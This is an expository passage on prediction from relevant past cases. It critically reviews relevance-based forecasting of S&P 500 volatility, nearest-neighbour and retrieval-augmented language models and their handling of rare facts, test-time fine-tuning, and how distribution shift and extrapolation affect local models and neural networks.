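Czasonis, Kritzman and Turkington (2020) argued in *Addition by Subtraction* that regression forecasts can improve when they leave out the least relevant periods. The later version also varies the inputs. It makes a grid in which each cell combines one subset of the inputs with one rule for dropping cases, then blends the cells' predictions.

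The blend depends on a quantity called fit, the squared correlation between the weights in a prediction and the past outcomes:

$$\text{fit}_t=\rho(w_t,y)^2$$

Fit is high if the cases with large weights had consistently higher or consistently lower outcomes than those with small weights. It can be calculated before the outcome is known. In a talk published as State Street's *Relevance Based Prediction* (2023), the speaker contrasts fit with the R-squared of a regression, which is an average over good and bad predictions.

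However, fit can be high even when a prediction is badly wrong. With one input and no cases dropped, fit equals R-squared for almost every query. In the river example, the global line has a fit of 0.93 for both the 85 mm storm, where its prediction is reasonable, and the 10 mm storm, where it wrongly predicts a fall.

Each cell's share in the blend is proportional to its adjusted fit:

$$\text{adjusted fit}=K\left[\text{fit}+\tfrac12\left(\rho(w^{(+)},y)-\rho(w^{(-)},y)\right)^2\right]$$

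K is the number of inputs in the cell. The squared term compares weights formed from the kept cases, $w^{(+)}$, with those formed from the dropped cases, $w^{(-)}$. It favours a cell when the two groups show different patterns, because the dropped cases would then be a poor guide. Czasonis and colleagues argue that the blend avoids overfitting because fit tends to be low for small samples and the factor K penalises small sets of inputs.

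*The Virtue of Transparency* (2024), by the same three researchers, contrasts relevance-based prediction, which uses relatively few inputs at a time in many combinations, with a single complex model that uses many inputs at once for every query.

### The two-regime example again

The example with 980 ordinary and 20 stress cases is a useful test of the method. The correct prediction for the stress query at x = +1 is −1. The ten stress cases that match the query have a relevance of 50. The ten with the opposite x score almost as high, at 48, because all 20 are far from the average on the stress indicator. Ordinary cases score 0 or −2. The predictions with both inputs are as follows:

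| Cases kept | All 1,000 | Most relevant fifth | Ten exact matches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction | 0.96 | −0.02 | −1 |

Keeping the most relevant fifth corrects only half of the linear model's mistake, because the outcomes of the two groups of stress cases nearly cancel. Using x alone gives 0.96, and using the stress indicator alone gives 0. The strictest rule in the volatility test described below also kept a fifth of the cases, and under that test's rules no blend could predict less than −0.02 here. The formula marks the stress cases as unusual but hardly separates them by the input that determines the outcome.

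### Predicting stock market volatility

The method is better suited to predicting volatility than to this example, because turbulent periods tend to follow turbulent periods. Czasonis and colleagues predicted the volatility of daily returns on the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, over the following three months. They used 14 inputs, including recent volatility and returns, interest rates, inflation, employment and the volatility implied by option prices. Their monthly forecasts ran from the start of 2000 to September 2023.

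The four networks had either one hidden layer, with 100 or 1,000 nodes, or ten hidden layers, with 10 or 100 nodes each. The relevance grid had more than 16,000 cells, so the researchers used a sample of 115 cells for each forecast. At least 15 of these were ordinary linear regressions, one with all the inputs and 14 with a single input. The table shows the root-mean-square error in percentage points of daily volatility, which averaged 1.1%.

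| Method | Correlation with outcomes | Error |
|---|---|---|
| Linear regression | 0.34 | 0.60 |
| Network, 1 layer of 1,000 nodes | 0.33 | 0.63 |
| Network, 1 layer of 100 nodes | 0.33 | 0.61 |
| Network, 10 layers of 10 nodes | 0.45 | 0.56 |
| Network, 10 layers of 100 nodes | 0.54 | 0.53 |
| Relevance-based prediction, all forecasts | 0.52 | 0.54 |
| Relevance-based prediction, half with highest fit | 0.66 | 0.50 |

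Relevance-based prediction clearly beat linear regression and roughly tied with the best network. The gap of 0.02 between their correlations means little, because the monthly forecasts overlap and cover only 96 separate quarters. Relevance-based predictions also had a correlation of 0.87 with the network's predictions, so the two methods evidently picked up much the same patterns. Relevance-based prediction has a practical advantage because, as Czasonis and colleagues point out, nobody would have known in advance which of the four networks to choose.

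The working-paper version, *Transparent Alternative to Neural Networks* by Czasonis, Kritzman and Turkington, lists as a takeaway that relevance-based prediction is more effective than neural networks. Only the high-fit half supports this, and that comparison is uneven because the networks' scores cover every month, including those in which relevance-based prediction had low fit. The high-fit months may have been easier for any method, so a fair test would score the networks on the same months or on the half of their forecasts in which they were most confident. Confidence can be measured for networks too. In *Confidence Revisited*, Czasonis, Kritzman and colleagues mention resampling and conformal prediction, two ways to estimate a machine learning model's uncertainty from data.

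The rise in correlation from 0.52 to 0.66 also makes the improvement look larger than it was, since the error fell only from 0.54 to 0.50. Outcomes probably varied more in the high-fit months, when volatility averaged 1.66% after high forecasts and 0.67% after low ones, compared with 1.24% and 0.73% in the low-fit months. A wider range of outcomes raises the correlation even if the typical error stays the same.

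#### What the test reveals about crises

The test comes closest to unusual conditions when it compares the highest quarter of each method's forecasts. Volatility after these forecasts averaged 1.45% for relevance-based prediction, 1.47% for the best network and 1.34% for linear regression. This comparison selects months by forecast, so it avoids the forecaster's dilemma. But crisis months make up far less than a quarter of all months, and relevance-based prediction and the best network again did equally well.

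A better test of which method handles unusual markets best would compare them all on the 5% of months with the highest informativeness of the query, info(x_t). Prediction from relevant past cases already computes this quantity, which measures how unusual present conditions are and is known before the outcome.

A local method can normally add a new case as soon as its outcome is known, but the study did not test this possible advantage. Czasonis and colleagues updated the data only every five years for both the networks and relevance-based prediction. This kept the comparison equal, but the forecasts made in early 2009 drew on data that ended in September 2004 and could not use the crash of autumn 2008.

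### The forecast of January 2008

Relevance-based prediction can list the past periods behind each forecast. Czasonis and colleagues illustrate this with January 2008, early in the global financial crisis. The method predicted a daily volatility of 1.3% for the next three months, and actual volatility was 1.4%. The three most relevant months were October 1987, when the stock market crashed, November 1987, and October 1990, after Iraq's invasion of Kuwait. The least relevant were quiet months in 1994 and 1995, which had slightly negative weights.

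Those earlier shocks contributed only a small part of the forecast. October 1987 had a weight of 5%, more than ten times the average of 0.44% across the roughly 225 months of data. The other two had weights of 3% each, so the three together made up 11% of the total. Multiplying their weights by the volatility that followed them gives 0.18 percentage points of the 1.3% forecast. The rest came from less relevant months.

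The second example, June 2014, was a calm month. The most relevant months were in mid-2004, and the crashes of October 1987 and October 2008 had weights of −0.6% and −0.7%. An extreme case can therefore lower the forecast for a calm market. The prediction of 0.6% was correct to one decimal place. Its fit was 19.9%, against 11.4% for January 2008, so in this pair the method assigned higher confidence to its prediction for the ordinary market.

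Seeing the cases also lets a forecaster check them. Someone who thinks the trading practices behind the 1987 crash no longer exist could discount that month, which would be hard with a trained network. This is an advantage in a crisis, when only a few past periods are relevant and each may have had its own causes. However, the method's designers chose the two examples, so they are not evidence of its accuracy.

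### The cost of dropping cases

A critique published in 2026 disputes the claim that relevance weighting should do at least as well as linear regression when some past cases matter more than others. It tests the claim with a simple nonlinear example, simulations that imitate the irregular distributions of financial data, and real returns on global asset classes, used to predict S&P 500 returns. Relevance weighting did not generally improve on linear regression in any of the three tests. Dropping the *most* relevant cases often gave forecasts that were as good or better.

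The critics' explanation is the trade-off between bias and variance. When the signal is weak and the data are noisy, as in financial markets, the variance added by relying on fewer cases outweighs the reduction in bias.

The method's formula shows how much dropping cases can increase a prediction's variance. Suppose the same linear relationship holds everywhere, the single input is normally distributed, and the query lies two standard deviations from the mean. In a large sample, keeping only the more relevant half of the cases gives the same prediction on average as linear regression, but with 29% higher variance. Keeping only the most relevant fifth raises the variance by 71%. Dropping cases therefore improves accuracy only if it removes enough bias to outweigh the added variance.

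Ordinary cases can be useful even when a rare regime really is different. Boot and Pick (2016), in *Optimal forecasts Markov switching*, derived the weights that minimise squared forecast error in models where the economy switches between regimes at random. They found that the best forecast pools observations from all regimes, even if the forecaster knows which regime each one belongs to.

A simplified calculation shows why. Suppose we want to estimate the average outcome under stress from 20 stress cases and 980 ordinary ones, with a noise variance of 1. The table gives the expected squared error of three estimates for two possible differences between the true stress and ordinary averages.

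| Difference between regimes | Stress cases only | Ordinary cases only | Best mixture | Weight on ordinary cases in the mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.050 | 0.041 | 0.023 | 55% |
| 2 | 0.050 | 4.0 | 0.049 | 1% |

Ordinary cases are nearly useless when the regimes differ greatly, but if the difference is slight, the best forecast gives them more than half the weight, and leaving them out doubles the error. A forecaster therefore needs to know how different a crisis is, as well as which past months resemble it, and can learn little about the size of that difference from a few noisy crises.

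The critique concerns returns, which are much harder to predict than volatility, so it does not overturn the volatility result. It also uses linear regression as its benchmark, so it offers no evidence on whether neural networks do better in unusual markets. However, its results count against a general rule that unusual cases deserve more weight.

### A comparison with a recurrent network

In *Interpretability of Financial Machine Learning Models*, de la Borbolla Monge, O'Connor and colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) compared the method with a different kind of network. They predicted S&P 500 volatility one month ahead from 11 inputs. Their network was a gated recurrent unit (GRU), which reads the last 18 months in order and learns what to remember and what to forget.

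They tested two versions of relevance-based prediction. The single-cell version used all the inputs and kept the more relevant half of the cases. The many-cell version blended predictions from each input alone and from all of them together, using either all the cases or only the more relevant half. In one test, the methods learned from 1980–2013 and predicted 2014–2025. In the other, they learned from a moving 15-year window and predicted 1996–2025. The table shows R-squared, which is 0 for a forecast that always equals the average of the test period and negative for anything worse.

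| Method | Fixed training period | Moving window |
|---|---|---|
| Relevance-based prediction, many cells | 0.21 | 0.39 |
| Linear regression | 0.09 | 0.33 |
| Relevance-based prediction, single cell | −0.07 | 0.19 |
| GRU | −0.05 | −54 |
| GRU first trained on artificial data | −0.12 | −1.4 |

The many-cell version did best in both tests, but the GRU's failure is weak evidence about neural networks in general. The GRU had about 26,000 parameters and only about 300 training cases. With the moving window, its squared error was 55 times that of a constant forecast, so its training had clearly gone wrong. Bejarano, Desai and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Do Deep Learning Methods Improve Financial Forecasts?* that the newest deep learning methods work best on data with rich, repeating structures, which a few hundred months of economic statistics are unlikely to contain.

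Comparing the two relevance-based versions is more informative. The single-cell version, which always dropped half the cases, did worse than linear regression both times, which is consistent with the critics' argument. De la Borbolla Monge and colleagues infer that the method gains more from combining different sets of inputs than from dropping less relevant cases. If so, its success on volatility only weakly supports the idea that forecasts should rely on the most relevant past cases.

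With the moving window, the many-cell version had a squared error 10% below that of linear regression but the same average absolute error, so it probably made fewer large misses. Large misses are most likely when volatility jumps, so this result fits better with an advantage in turbulent months. The published scores do not separate those months from the rest.

De la Borbolla Monge and colleagues also simulated an economy that switched between calm and stress, with different relations between inputs and outcomes in each. They tested only the single-cell version because the calculations were slow, with one cell taking around eight minutes for 1,000 observations. It did slightly better than linear regression, mainly in the more complex scenarios, but they caution that the difference may be due to chance. Stress made up a third of the simulated months, so a method had many more examples of it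 to learn from than it would have of crises in real markets.

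## Does looking up stored examples help language models with rare words and facts?

Looking up stored text helps language models most with obscure facts, but taking a vote among similar passages can hurt on questions that take several steps of reasoning. Because the models train on billions of sentences, researchers can count how often a fact occurs in the training text and compare that with how well a model recalls it. The leading models of 2026 still recall obscure facts less well than familiar ones, though the gap shrinks when they reason before answering.

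### Nearest-neighbour language models

A language model gives a probability to every possible next word, based on the words so far. Khandelwal, Levy and colleagues (2019), in *Generalization through Memorization*, combined such a network with a local model. They ran a trained network over a collection of text and stored an entry for every word in it. Each entry holds the word itself and a list of 1,024 numbers, the network's internal representation of the words before it (the context). Predicting the next word of a new text then takes four steps:

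1. Compute the same kind of list for the new context, x.
2. Find the k stored contexts closest to it.
3. Give each word that followed one of them a share of probability that shrinks with distance.
4. Mix these probabilities with the network's own.

For a candidate word y, with $y_i$ the word that followed stored context $x_i$, the last two steps are

$$p_{\text{near}}(y\mid x)=\frac{\sum_{i=1}^{k}\mathbf{1}\{y_i=y\}\,e^{-d(x,x_i)}}{\sum_{i=1}^{k}e^{-d(x,x_i)}}$$

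$$p(y\mid x)=\lambda\,p_{\text{near}}(y\mid x)+(1-\lambda)\,p_{\text{network}}(y\mid x)$$

The first formula is the kernel-weighted average from the river example, with words in place of water levels. The network both makes its own prediction and supplies the measure of distance.

Suppose a text begins "The capital of Tuvalu is", and the network has learned little about Tuvalu. The closest stored context, at distance 1, continues with "Funafuti". Two other contexts, about Fiji and Samoa, are at distance 3 and continue with "Suva" and "Apia". The three contexts' weights before scaling are 0.37, 0.05 and 0.05. With λ = 0.25, the probabilities are as follows.

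| Next word | Network | Neighbours | Mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Funafuti | 0.10 | 0.79 | 0.27 |
| Suva | 0.30 | 0.11 | 0.25 |
| Apia | 0.10 | 0.11 | 0.10 |

The network alone would have chosen Suva.

Khandelwal and colleagues tested the method on WikiText-103, a collection of 103 million words from Wikipedia, using 1,024 neighbours. They measured perplexity. A model with a perplexity of 20 is as uncertain as if it were choosing evenly among 20 words. Adding the neighbours reduced perplexity from 18.65 to 16.12. Looking up earlier passages of the same document as well reduced it to 15.79, a record at the time.

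The stored text was the network's own training text, so the improvement did not come from new information. To test whether a network could match this improvement by memorising, the researchers trained one without dropout, which discourages memorisation, until it predicted every word of its training text correctly. Mixing this network with the original one lowered perplexity by only 0.1, compared with 1.9 for the neighbours. Memorised examples helped Feldman and Zhang's image classifiers, but in this test memorising gave little of the improvement that came from looking examples up.

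Khandelwal and colleagues examined cases where the neighbours did much better than the network and mostly found rare patterns, such as names, facts and sentences that nearly repeated one in the training text. For one sentence about the Gallipoli campaign, the network gave the correct next word a probability of 0.025. The neighbours gave it 0.995 because the training text contained an almost identical sentence, so some of the benefit came from repeated text. The researchers picked these examples by hand and did not score rare words separately.

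With the mixing formula, a few successes can outweigh many failures. In the Gallipoli example, the formula raises the probability of the correct word from 0.025 to 0.27. When the neighbours are useless, the correct word's probability falls only to three quarters of what the network gave it. On the logarithmic scale behind perplexity, one success like the Gallipoli example makes up for about eight such failures.

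### Accuracy and the number of relevant documents

A rare fact may appear in only a few of the millions of documents in a model's training data. In *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022) counted the documents that mentioned both the subject of a question and its answer. For a question about where the poet Dante was born, they counted the documents that mentioned both Dante and Florence. BLOOM, a model with 176 billion parameters, correctly answered about 25% of trivia questions when there were around ten such documents and more than 55% when there were around 10,000.

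Questions about obscure subjects don't seem to be harder in themselves, since people who had the background text in front of them did best on the questions with the fewest relevant documents. Kandpal and colleagues also trained a model with 4.8 billion parameters twice, the second time without the relevant documents for a sample of questions. Removing the documents sharply reduced accuracy on questions that had many of them, but made little difference on questions that had only a few, because both versions did badly on those.

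Performance on rare facts improved only slowly with model size. If the trend continued, BLOOM would need more than 10¹⁸ parameters to match people on questions with fewer than 100 relevant documents.

Retrieval, in which a search program adds relevant passages to the question before the model answers, was more promising. Adding three paragraphs from Wikipedia improved accuracy at every frequency, and most for rare facts. When Kandpal and colleagues supplied the correct paragraph, the models did best on the rarest facts, as people had.

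#### When retrieval hurts

For *When Not to Trust Language Models* (2022), Mallen, Asai and colleagues wrote 14,000 questions about subjects ranging from famous to obscure, as measured by Wikipedia page views. On the 4,000 questions about the least popular subjects, a 20-billion-parameter model scored 16% and the much larger GPT-3 scored 19%. When given one retrieved paragraph per question, a model with only 2.7 billion parameters did better on these questions than GPT-3 did without retrieval.

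Retrieval helped little with questions about popular subjects and sometimes made the answers worse. Across all the questions, it changed 17% of GPT-3's answers from wrong to right and 10% from right to wrong. The retrieved paragraph contained the correct answer for 88% of the questions where retrieval corrected GPT-3, but for only 14% of those where it introduced an error. Retrieval raised GPT-3's score from 34% to 41%. Always choosing the better of its two answers would have raised the score to 51%.

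The researchers partly achieved this with a simple rule. They gave GPT-3 a retrieved paragraph for questions below a popularity threshold, and had it write its own background paragraph before answering the rest. This raised accuracy to 46.5%, 5.3 percentage points higher than the best method that treated all questions alike. How much the model should rely on stored cases depended on how rare the query was, as did the best neighbourhood size k.

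### Leading models in 2026

*Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) tested whether current models fail on rare facts because they never stored them or because they cannot recall them. It used 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. To test storage, it gave a model the passage leading up to a fact and checked whether the model could supply the fact. To test recall, it asked four questions about the fact without the passage. Two of these ran in reverse, for example asking which band first played at a certain club instead of where the band first played.

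GPT-5 and the Gemini 3 models had stored 95–98% of the facts. The table shows results for Gemini 3 Pro. "Rare" facts come from the least-viewed fifth of pages, and "popular" facts from the most-viewed fifth. The recall figures cover only facts that the model had stored.

| | Rare | Popular | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stored | 94.5% | 99.5% | 5 |
| Recalled immediately | 63.3% | 84.6% | 21 |
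| Recalled after reasoning | 83.4% | 95.9% | 12.5 |

These results count against the idea that common facts crowd rare ones out of a large network. The model had stored most of the rare facts, but often failed to produce them when the question did not resemble the passage that contained them. *ShadowBench* (2026) reports a related weakness in models up to GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Larger models had memorised more obscure facts, but still depended on the subject being explicitly named to recall them. A nearest-neighbour search with a poor distance measure fails in a similar way, because the right case is stored but the search does not find it.

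However, even a little-read Wikipedia page is fairly prominent. Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026), in *Predictable Confabulations*, looked further into the tail by asking 38 models for ten scholarly references on each of 24 topics. They scored each reference from 0 to 1 for accuracy and relevance. For 16 models of known size, the results roughly followed

$$\text{quality}=\sigma\left(1.48\log_{10}P+0.46\log_{10}S+c\right)$$

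where P is the number of parameters, S is the number of published works on the topic, c is a constant, and σ is an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1. Dividing 1.48 by 0.46 gives 3.2, so by this formula a model ten times as large does equally well on a topic about 1,600 times rarer.

DeepSeek V4 Pro, which has 1.6 trillion parameters, scored 0.90 for its references on climate change but 0.43 on preventing school dropout in rural areas. The first topic has about 1.2 million published works and the second has 32. Part of the gap in scores may come from the task, since ten correct references would be nearly a third of everything published on the second topic. Across all 24 topics, the model's score was almost uncorrelated with the number of works. *The Chronicles of RiDiC* (2026) found that in longer answers, GPT-5's factual accuracy was 0.74–0.88 for popular subjects and 0.50–0.63 for rare ones.

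Access to outside information can nearly eliminate such errors on some tests. Leading models scored almost perfectly on the short factual questions in *SimpleQA Verified* (2025) when they could use tools. Smith and colleagues recommend retrieval for the rarest topics because, by their formula, DeepSeek would need about 50 trillion parameters to score 0.90 on rural school dropout.

But the search itself is harder for rare subjects. Many search programs use a neural network to turn questions and passages into lists of numbers, then look for the closest match. According to *With Argus Eyes* (2026), these programs are systematically weaker on rare subjects, so adding retrieval does not by itself close the gap. In *RPDR* (2026), an older method that matches keywords found better passages for rare subjects than ordinary networks did. After extra training on examples of rare subjects, a network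 outperformed the keyword method by about 12%.

### Questions that need several steps

Lower perplexity does not guarantee better answers. In *Great Memory, Shallow Reasoning*, Geng, Zhao and Rush (2024) used Khandelwal and colleagues' method to add nearest-neighbour lookup to three language models with seven or eight billion parameters. One store of text held 610 million tokens from Wikipedia, news and reviews, and another held 200 million from mathematics textbooks. The table shows some results with the first store. All rows except the first give accuracy in per cent.

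| Test | Llama 2 alone | With neighbours | Llama 3 alone | With neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity on Wikipedia | 10.6 | 9.7 | 9.7 | 9.3 |
| Positive or negative review | 74.6 | 77.0 | 79.1 | 80.5 |
| Combining two facts (HotpotQA) | 22.7 | 22.5 | 25.1 | 24.5 |
| Science exam (ARC-Challenge) | 41.8 | 38.3 | 44.9 | 43.9 |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 14.8 | 12.1 | 45.7 | 44.3 |

The neighbours tended to help on tasks that depend on recognising familiar patterns, such as judging a review or naming the topic of a text, and to hurt on tasks that need several pieces of information. Many of the differences are small, and there were exceptions in both groups of tasks. For example, Llama 3's accuracy fell from 71% to 61% on judging whether one sentence follows from another, which is a pattern task.

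Similar wording can mislead a model that looks up stored examples. When asked for the largest supermarket chain in Britain, one model correctly answered Tesco on its own, but answered Asda when it used stored neighbours. One of the closest stored contexts ended in "Supermarket giant", and the next word was "Asda". That phrase resembles the question, but it doesn't mean that Asda is the largest chain.

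Another question asked which actor had starred in *Stargate SG-1* and appeared as a guest in *Twin Peaks*. The neighbours were passages about *Stargate* that continued with the names of its actors, and the model chose an actor who had starred in *Stargate SG-1* but had not appeared in *Twin Peaks*. In a third case, the model had to add up three violins, three trombones, a flute and four trumpets. The neighbours came from unrelated passages in which the next word was a number, and they changed the model's answer from 11, which was correct, to 10.

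In each case, a context with similar wording had a different correct continuation. A vote among neighbours works when similar contexts lead to the same next word. When a question combines two facts, there may be no stored context that resembles the whole question and is followed by the answer. The answer to a sum depends on its numbers, which have little effect on the measured distance between contexts.

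The mixing formula explains how perplexity can improve while answers get worse. Suppose the correct answer is Tesco, the network gives Tesco a probability of 0.5 and Asda 0.3, and all the neighbours are examples of Asda. With λ = 0.25, Tesco drops to 0.375 and Asda rises to 0.475. Tesco loses only a quarter of its probability, which raises perplexity only slightly, but the model now predicts Asda.

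Better retrieval would help, but only up to a point. Geng and colleagues added the test questions and their answers to the store, so that the correct answer was always among the neighbours. Llama 3's accuracy on HotpotQA then rose from 25% to 50%. With the ordinary store, the best weight for the neighbours on this test was close to zero.

These limits apply to a method in which neighbours vote on the next word. A model that receives retrieved passages with the question can combine facts from several of them, so the results are weaker evidence about the kind of retrieval in common use today. The models tested were also small by current standards.

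### Fine-tuning on a query's neighbours

Another approach uses the neighbours to change the network itself. Fine-tuning means training an existing network a little further on selected data. Hardt and Sun (2023), in *Test-Time Training on Nearest Neighbors for Large Language Models*, did this separately for every query. Their system finds the 50 most similar texts in a large collection and takes one training step on each, starting with the closest:

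$$\theta_i=\theta_{i-1}-\gamma\,\nabla_\theta\,\ell\left(z_{(i)};\theta_{i-1}\right),\qquad i=1,\dots,50$$

Here θ₀ holds the original parameters, $z_{(i)}$ is the i-th closest text, ℓ is the prediction error on it, and γ is the learning rate. Long texts take several steps. The network predicts with the final parameters, then the system restores the original ones. Each query therefore gets its own local model, which starts from a global fit. Bottou and Vapnik's 1992 local training changed only a network's last layer.

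The table shows results for a version of GPT-2 with 774 million parameters, in bits per byte, which is the number of bits the model would need to encode each byte of text. Lower is better. The "mixed" column gives results for a simplified nearest-neighbour language model.

| Text | Network alone | Neighbours in the prompt | Mixed | Fine-tuned on neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 22 types | 1.07 | 1.06 | 0.99 | 0.85 |
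| Computer code | 1.95 | 1.88 | 1.06 | 0.51 |
| Company emails | 1.44 | 1.28 | 1.16 | 0.72 |
| Web pages | 0.96 | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.88 |
| Books (BookCorpus2) | 0.96 | 0.95 | 0.96 | 1.00 |

The large gain on code partly reflects new information, because GPT-2 had not trained on such code. The 8% improvement on web pages gives a better idea of the benefit of locality, because web pages resemble GPT-2's training text. The comparison with prompts is somewhat unfair, because GPT-2 had no training in using retrieved text.

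Fine-tuning for every query takes a lot of storage and computing time. Hardt and Sun stored 2.1 terabytes of text and search data across 180 servers, and each search took a little over a second. Training on the neighbours took additional time, although the first 20 provided most of the gain. Neighbours that closely resemble one another add little. *Efficiently Learning at Test-Time* (2024) presents SIFT, which chooses texts for diversity as well as relevance.

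#### Why it might work

Hübotter, Wolf and colleagues (2025), in *Specialization after Generalization*, propose an explanation for why fine-tuning on neighbours helps when the network has already learned from them. They suggest that even large networks have too little capacity to represent everything accurately at once. A network has to represent more concepts than it has dimensions, so the concepts overlap and interfere. Only a few concepts matter near any one query, so fine-tuning can temporarily improve those at the expense of the rest.

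They worked this out for a simplified model with $d_1$ concepts and $d_2$ dimensions, in which each input involves only s concepts. In one example, a single global fit has an average squared error of

$$1-\frac{d_2}{d_1}$$

where always predicting zero would give an error of 1. With 512 dimensions for 4,096 concepts, the error is 0.875. A local fit to k neighbours with noise variance σ² has an error of at most about

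$$\frac{\sigma^2\,s\,\log(d_1/s)}{k}$$

up to a constant factor. This barely grows with the total number of concepts. The result holds only if the neighbourhood is small enough for a few concepts to describe it, so k cannot grow without limit.

Experiments on images fit this explanation. Retraining the last layer on each image's 50 nearest neighbours raised accuracy on ImageNet from 78.3% to 79.4%. A neighbourhood contained about 180 concepts, but a classifier that used only about 40 of them did just as well. On handwritten digits, local training raised accuracy from 98.6% to 99.0%. Each local classifier became better near its own query but much worse elsewhere, and when the researchers applied ten of them to all the digits, accuracy was only 36%.

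The advantage of local training shrank as networks grew, for both image and language models. Hübotter and colleagues fine-tuned language models with up to seven billion parameters, so they did not test whether any advantage remains in the leading models. They also reported average accuracy over all queries, without separate scores for rare ones.

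## When does a change in the world make past cases misleading?

A past case misleads when its outcome no longer indicates what will follow similar conditions today. Whether this happens depends on what has changed. The probability of inputs x occurring together with outcome y is the product of two factors:

$$p(x,y)=p(x)\,p(y\mid x)$$

*Understanding the Limits of Deep Tabular Methods with Temporal Shift* (Cai and Ye, 2025) distinguishes three kinds of shift: covariate shift, a change in how common different inputs are (p(x)); concept shift, a change in how outcomes depend on inputs (p(y | x)); and label shift, a change in how often each outcome occurs. All three can occur at once in data collected over time. For a local model, new inputs should also stay within the range of the old ones, because inputs outside it may have no close neighbours.

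### When unusual conditions become common

Suppose heavy storms become more frequent on the town's river, but a storm of a given size still raises the water as much as before. The records of past storms are all still valid for prediction, but a local model's average accuracy can drop because more queries now involve heavy storms, for which past cases are scarce.

In the earlier example with a dense and a sparse half, k = 50 limited the squared error to 0.020 in the dense half and 1.02 in the sparse half. The average is 0.03 when 99% of queries come from the dense half. If half the queries start coming from the sparse half, the average rises to 0.52, even though every stored outcome is still correct. Choosing k again for the new mix gives k = 14 and lowers the average to 0.11.

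Kpotufe and Martinet (2018), in *Marginal Singularity, and the Benefits of Labels in Covariate-Shift*, analysed how much old cases help a nearest-neighbour classifier after a covariate shift. Their transfer exponent γ describes how quickly old cases become scarce close to new queries. The share of old cases that fall within a small ball of radius r around a query, divided by the share of new queries that fall within it, may shrink as the ball shrinks, but no faster than $r^\gamma$. If the density of old cases is everywhere at least some fixed fraction of the density of new queries, γ is 0. If the density of old cases falls to zero at a point where new queries remain common, in proportion to the distance from that point, γ is 1. For queries outside the range of the old cases, γ is infinite.

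Suppose there are d inputs, the chance of each category changes smoothly with them, and new queries cover their range fairly evenly. With a suitable k, the classifier's error exceeds the lowest possible error by at most a constant times

$$\left(n_{\text{old}}^{(d+2)/(d+2+\gamma)}+n_{\text{new}}\right)^{-(\beta+1)/(d+2)}$$

Here $n_{\text{old}}$ and $n_{\text{new}}$ are the numbers of old and new cases with known categories, and β is larger when fewer queries are about equally likely to belong to either category. The first term in the brackets converts old cases into an equivalent number of new ones. For one input and 10,000 old cases, ignoring constant factors, the conversion works as follows.

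| γ | 0 | 1 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equivalent number of new cases | 10,000 | 1,000 | 100 |
| Best k | 464 | 100 | 22 |

Collecting 100 new cases therefore doubles the useful data if γ is 3, but adds only 1% if γ is 0. Kpotufe and Martinet also proved that, for β up to d, no other classifier can guarantee a result that is better by more than a constant factor, even if it is given exactly how common every input is. This limit, like Zhao and Lai's, also applies to neural networks.

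A rigid global model has an additional problem, because its parameters reflect the old mix of cases. In the two-regime example, the linear model had an average squared error of 0.078 when stress made up 2% of cases. If stress makes up half of queries, its error rises to 1.92, almost twice that of always predicting zero. The ten nearest neighbours still predict perfectly, and so does the global model with a term for the product of the inputs.

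### Conditions outside the old range

Suppose a town forecasts the afternoon's highest temperature from the morning's temperature, and its three hottest days on record were these.

| Morning (°C) | 22 | 24 | 26 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Afternoon maximum (°C) | 34 | 36 | 38 |

One morning it is 28 °C. The forecast is 38 °C with k = 1, 37 °C with k = 2, and 36 °C with k = 3. As in the example of the 110 mm storm, an average of past outcomes cannot exceed the highest of them, so no k yields 39 °C. A straight line fitted to the nearby cases gives 40 °C, which is correct only if the trend continues.

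A neural network has no such ceiling, so its forecast depends on how its formula continues beyond the data. In *How Neural Networks Extrapolate*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020) trained simple networks with the ReLU activation function on various curves. Outside the training range, the predictions almost immediately became straight lines along any direction from the origin, and a fitted line accounted for more than 99% of their variation. They also proved that the slope approaches a constant for very wide networks with two layers.

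A network of this kind could forecast 40 °C, but its forecasts could also be badly wrong if the relation is curved. *Exactness at Inference* (2026) describes ReLU networks trained on the curve y = x² between −3 and 3. Such a network fits the curve with straight segments, and the outermost segments continue indefinitely because there is no data beyond the range to bend them. If the last segment has the curve's slope at x = 3, the network predicts 27 at x = 6, where the true value is 36.

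Neural networks can extrapolate badly even when the true relation is linear. Xu and colleagues proved that very wide ReLU networks learn a linear function everywhere if the training data extend in all directions from the origin. When they held one input constant during training, or allowed some inputs only positive values, the errors outside the training data were much larger. Other activation functions helped when they resembled the target curve. A two-layer network with a quadratic activation extrapolated quadratic functions well, but a four-layer one did not.

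Networks with many inputs often drift towards a constant prediction instead as those inputs become less familiar. In *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023) found this in image and text models trained on eight data sets and tested on increasingly unfamiliar inputs, such as rotated digits and sketches of objects known from photographs. The constant was often close to the best answer a model could give without seeing the input. For squared error, that answer is the average training outcome. On an unprecedented day, a temperature network that behaved this way would move away from 38 °C towards the average for all days, and would do worse than the single nearest neighbour.

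Kang and colleagues found that the drift occurs because patterns in unfamiliar inputs overlap less with those the weights respond to, so the signal shrinks from layer to layer. The output then depends mostly on the constants added at each node, which are the same for every input. Exceptions included adversarial inputs, which are deliberately altered to fool a network. The researchers do not claim to know exactly when the drift occurs.

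A neural network's drift toward a constant answer can be useful if that answer is cautious. In one experiment, the models predicted a reward of +1 for naming the right class, −4 for naming a wrong one and 0 for declining to answer. With ten equally common classes, always naming the same class earns an average of −3.5. A network that reverts to this constant will decline to answer, because declining earns 0. A local model that averages nearby cases does not revert this way. Its forecast stays near the values at the edge of the data, however far away the query is.

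Straight-line continuation and drift towards a constant are compatible because they occur with different kinds of unfamiliar input. In the experiments by Xu and colleagues, the inputs grew larger than any in training, while a sketch or a rotated digit has numbers of ordinary size in an unfamiliar arrangement. Real hazards can combine larger values with unfamiliar arrangements. The deterministic weather networks whose forecasts of record-breaking events were too mild evidently did not continue the trend in full.

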